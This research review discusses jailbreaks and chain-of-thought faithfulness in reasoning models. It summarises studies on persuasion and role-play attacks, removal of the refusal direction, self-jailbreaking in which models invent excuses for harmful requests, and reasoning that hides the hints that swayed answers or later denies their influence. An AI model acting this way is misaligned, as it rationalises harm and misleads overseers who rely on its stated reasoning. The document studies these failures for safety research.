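The models refused some requests every time, especially Qwen3 and GPT-OSS. For these requests, the model may have settled on refusing before it started reasoning, or it may have decided to refuse during its reasoning each time.

To find out when the decision forms, Yamaguchi and colleagues picked requests whose outcome depended heavily on the chain. They cut each chain off after each sentence in turn and had the model finish it ten times from each cut. The first sentence often settled the outcome on a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, while the outcome became certain more gradually on GPT-OSS.

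In one example, the distilled Llama model's compliance averaged 0.98 when its reasoning opened with the model itself trying to work out a crime, and 0.00 when the opening said that someone else was asking about the crime. The same two openings gave 1.00 and 0.13 on a Qwen model distilled from the same teacher. Another first-person opening scored only 0.18 on the Llama model, so grammatical person doesn't fully explain the difference.

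These openings contain no argument and hardly differ in meaning. Refusal in the distilled model can therefore be about as shallow as in Llama 2, where it depended on the first few words of the reply. Reasons could matter more in GPT-OSS, because later sentences can still change the outcome. GPT-OSS and the distilled model differ in size as well as training, so it is unclear what causes the contrast.

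Yamaguchi and colleagues also computed a refusal direction for each model. Removing it made all four more likely to comply with harmful requests, but less reliably than in ordinary chat models. The removal also typically lowered performance on harmless reasoning tests by 5% to 30%.

### What the reasoning should show

If the strong form of the persuasion explanation is right, the model's reasoning should show it weighing the user's justification against the danger and accepting it. Under the weak form, a cue can work without being mentioned, though a model that notices a tactic might resist it. If the mechanical explanation is right, the reasoning should either ignore the cue or recognise the danger before the model complies anyway.

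Meincke and colleagues found that, in their reasoning, models sometimes identified a persuasion attempt. One wrote that the user was "trying to butter me up", so it had evidently processed the praise as flattery and not just as extra text. But Meincke and colleagues do not report how often such remarks appeared or whether refusals followed them, and praise still raised compliance overall.

Role-play seems to produce the other pattern, in which the model recognises the danger and complies anyway. *Knowing-but-doing* (Qin and colleagues, 2026), cited by Chowdhury and colleagues, reports harmful compliance under role-play even when the model acknowledged the safety risk in its reasoning. This agrees with the internal readings of harm under role-play, but neither result shows whether the model treated the harm as justified within the story.

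Qin and colleagues analyse these jailbreaks as moral disengagement, the psychologist Albert Bandura's term for the ways people switch off the self-reproach that normally restrains them, such as calling a harmful act a duty. To apply the idea to a model, one would want to see reasoning that excuses the harm, not just mentions it. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) similarly distinguishes cases where the model never notices the risk from cases where it recognises the risk, offers no excuse for the user and answers with a warning.

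Referring to safety policy in its reasoning may help a model refuse. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) assigned personas to two reasoning models, which then complied with 17.9% and 15.2% of harmful requests. References to safety policy and self-corrections were more common in the reasoning of the model that complied less. This is weak evidence, since it comes from an exploratory search for matching phrases in only two models, and their compliance rates were similar.

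The most systematic classification of how models reason about social cues comes from a study of moral choices, not jailbreaks. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) asked models which of two groups of people to save. They added a short cue, such as the user's own preference or a survey result, in two matched versions, one favouring each group. They classified whether the model claimed in its reasoning to follow, ignore or resist the cue, or didn't mention it.

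Turning reasoning on cut the effect of social pressure (the user's preference, an emotional appeal or an assigned role) by an average of 65%, but more than tripled the effect of three worked examples in which the favoured group was chosen. This may be because, in their reasoning, models often dismissed social pressure on principle but treated the examples as evidence of a hidden rule they were supposed to follow. Some cues backfired, and in those cases the models typically objected to unfairness or discrimination in their reasoning.

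If the same is true of harmful requests, it could help explain why commitment, which supplies an earlier answer as an example, had a much larger effect than praise on the reasoning models Meincke and colleagues tested.

### Excuses that the user never offered

*Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) shows that models can invent innocent purposes for harmful requests themselves, so the presence of such a purpose in a model's reasoning does not prove that the prompt persuaded it. Yong and Bach tested models that had received extra reasoning training, mostly in mathematics and code. These models answered 60% to 95% of a set of plainly worded harmful requests, up from fewer than 5% before the training.

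In 20% to 60% of these successes, the reasoning contained an excuse that was not in the prompt. The model might assume that the user was testing a company's security, or that the question was hypothetical. In more than 85% of the cases with an excuse, the reasoning also correctly described the request as harmful or illegal. When Yong and Bach asked directly, the models classified 95% to 99% of the requests as unsafe.

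Users supply these same excuses in many persuasive jailbreaks, so reasoning that accepts an academic purpose is poor evidence of persuasion unless it appears more often with the persuasive prompt than with its matched control.

Yong and Bach also tested whether the excuses matter. In 102 cases, they stopped one model after it wrote an excuse and had it rewrite that sentence until the excuse was gone. They compared the change in two readings of the model's hidden states, one for compliance and one for perceived harm.

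| Sentence | Change in compliance reading | Change in perceived harm |
|---|---|---|
| Excuse | +3.1 | −2.9 |
| Rewritten without an excuse | −0.2 | +0.1 |

Everything before the sentence was identical, so the sentence caused the difference. Artificially raising perceived harm after an excuse made the model refuse more often. This resembles the strong form of the persuasion explanation, because the model's assessment of the request shifts before it complies, although no one is persuading it.

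However, a model can write an excuse and still refuse. After Yong and Bach retrained the model with as few as 50 examples of reasoning about safety, it refused more than 95% of harmful requests, but about 37% of its safe replies still followed reasoning that contained an excuse. An excuse written before a harmful answer may therefore not have caused that answer.

### What the reasoning leaves out

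A cue can also affect a model's answer without appearing in the reasoning as a cause. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, gave 12 open reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, with and without a hint towards a wrong answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, Young checked for an acknowledgement of the hint in the reasoning.

Two methods of checking gave very different results. The first counted any telltale phrase, such as a mention of what the professor believes, and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of three models. The second had Claude Sonnet 4 judge every case by whether the answer depended on the hint.

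| Hint | Acknowledged, by phrases and panel | Acknowledged, by Claude's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly chose this answer before | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| Hidden data list this answer as correct | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The grading system expects this answer | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer without permission | 88.4% | 79.4% |

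The first two hints resemble commitment and authority, and Claude judged them to have the lowest rates. The reasoning nearly always mentioned the professor, but in almost half the cases it apparently did not present the professor's opinion as the basis for the answer. A study of jailbreaks that only searched for mentions of an expert would miss this difference.

In some cases where a model didn't mention the hint, the hint may not have caused it to change its answer. In another condition, Young added no text and only moved the wrong answer to the top of the list, and the models still switched to it 186 times. If chance produced as many switches in the first row of the table, the hint would not have caused 186 of the 650 changed answers there. Excluding those 186 would raise the share of changed answers where the model mentioned the hint from 35.5% to about 50%.

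The rates also depend on how researchers present a hint. Young reports that Chen and colleagues, using less explicit hints in 2025, found acknowledgement rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1, whereas Young found 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) compared a preference implied in the user's message with one stated outright in a tool's output. Of the 15 models, 12 more often wrote in their reasoning that they had decided to follow the implied preference. A model may therefore leave a cue out of its reasoning because of where the cue appeared, even if the cue affected its response.

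### Does the cue work through the reasoning?

Persuasion still worked on reasoning models, but it may have worked through their reasoning. A request from a sister, for example, might succeed because it leads the model to write that she is probably studying for an exam. The result therefore does not establish Meincke and colleagues' view that the susceptibility lies below explicit reasoning.

An experimenter could test this by swapping the reasoning between matched prompts. Let $C(p, r)$ be the compliance rate when the model sees prompt $p$ and then replies after reasoning $r$. The total effect of a cue splits into two parts:

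$$\underbrace{C(\text{cue}, r_{\text{cue}}) - C(\text{cue}, r_{\text{control}})}_{\text{through the reasoning}} + \underbrace{C(\text{cue}, r_{\text{control}}) - C(\text{control}, r_{\text{control}})}_{\text{around the reasoning}}$$

Compliance was 45% for the sister and 23% for the stranger, a gap of 22 points. Suppose that compliance was 30% when the sister's request was followed by reasoning written for the stranger's. Then the change in reasoning would account for 15 of the 22 points, and the request would directly account for the other 7. The experimenter would have to remove any mention of the stranger from the borrowed reasoning, and would need a model whose reasoning can be replaced, as it can in open models.

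Even if most of the effect passed through the reasoning, the reasons stated there might not have caused the compliance. In the distilled models, a small change in the opening sentence can determine the outcome. Swapping single sentences, as Yong and Bach did, and then checking the final reply would show whether a stated reason made a difference.

### How far people are comparable

People also give poor accounts of what influenced them. In an experiment by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, shoppers chose among four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the pair on the right. None mentioned position as a reason, and almost all denied that it had influenced them when asked.

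Blandfort and colleagues found something similar by questioning models after their choices. When a cue had backfired, the models identified it but denied that it had affected them 78% of the time. Some of these denials could be true, because if a cue raises the share of one choice from 40% to 60%, the model would probably have made about two-thirds of those choices anyway. The pattern also varied by model, with DeepSeek admitting the influence 92% of the time in a small number of cases.

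The comparison with the shoppers fits these follow-up questions better than it fits a chain of thought. The shoppers explained a choice they had already made, so their explanations could not have affected it. A model writes its reasoning first and then continues from it, which is why holding the reasoning fixed nearly determines the reply. In this respect, a chain of thought is closer to the excuses people make to themselves before doing something they think is wrong.

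Researchers can also test an open model's account by restarting its reasoning from the same sentence as many times as necessary, with the stated reason present or absent, and counting how often the model complies. This test is impossible with people, since Nisbett and Wilson could not return a shopper to the moment before the choice and remove a single thought.
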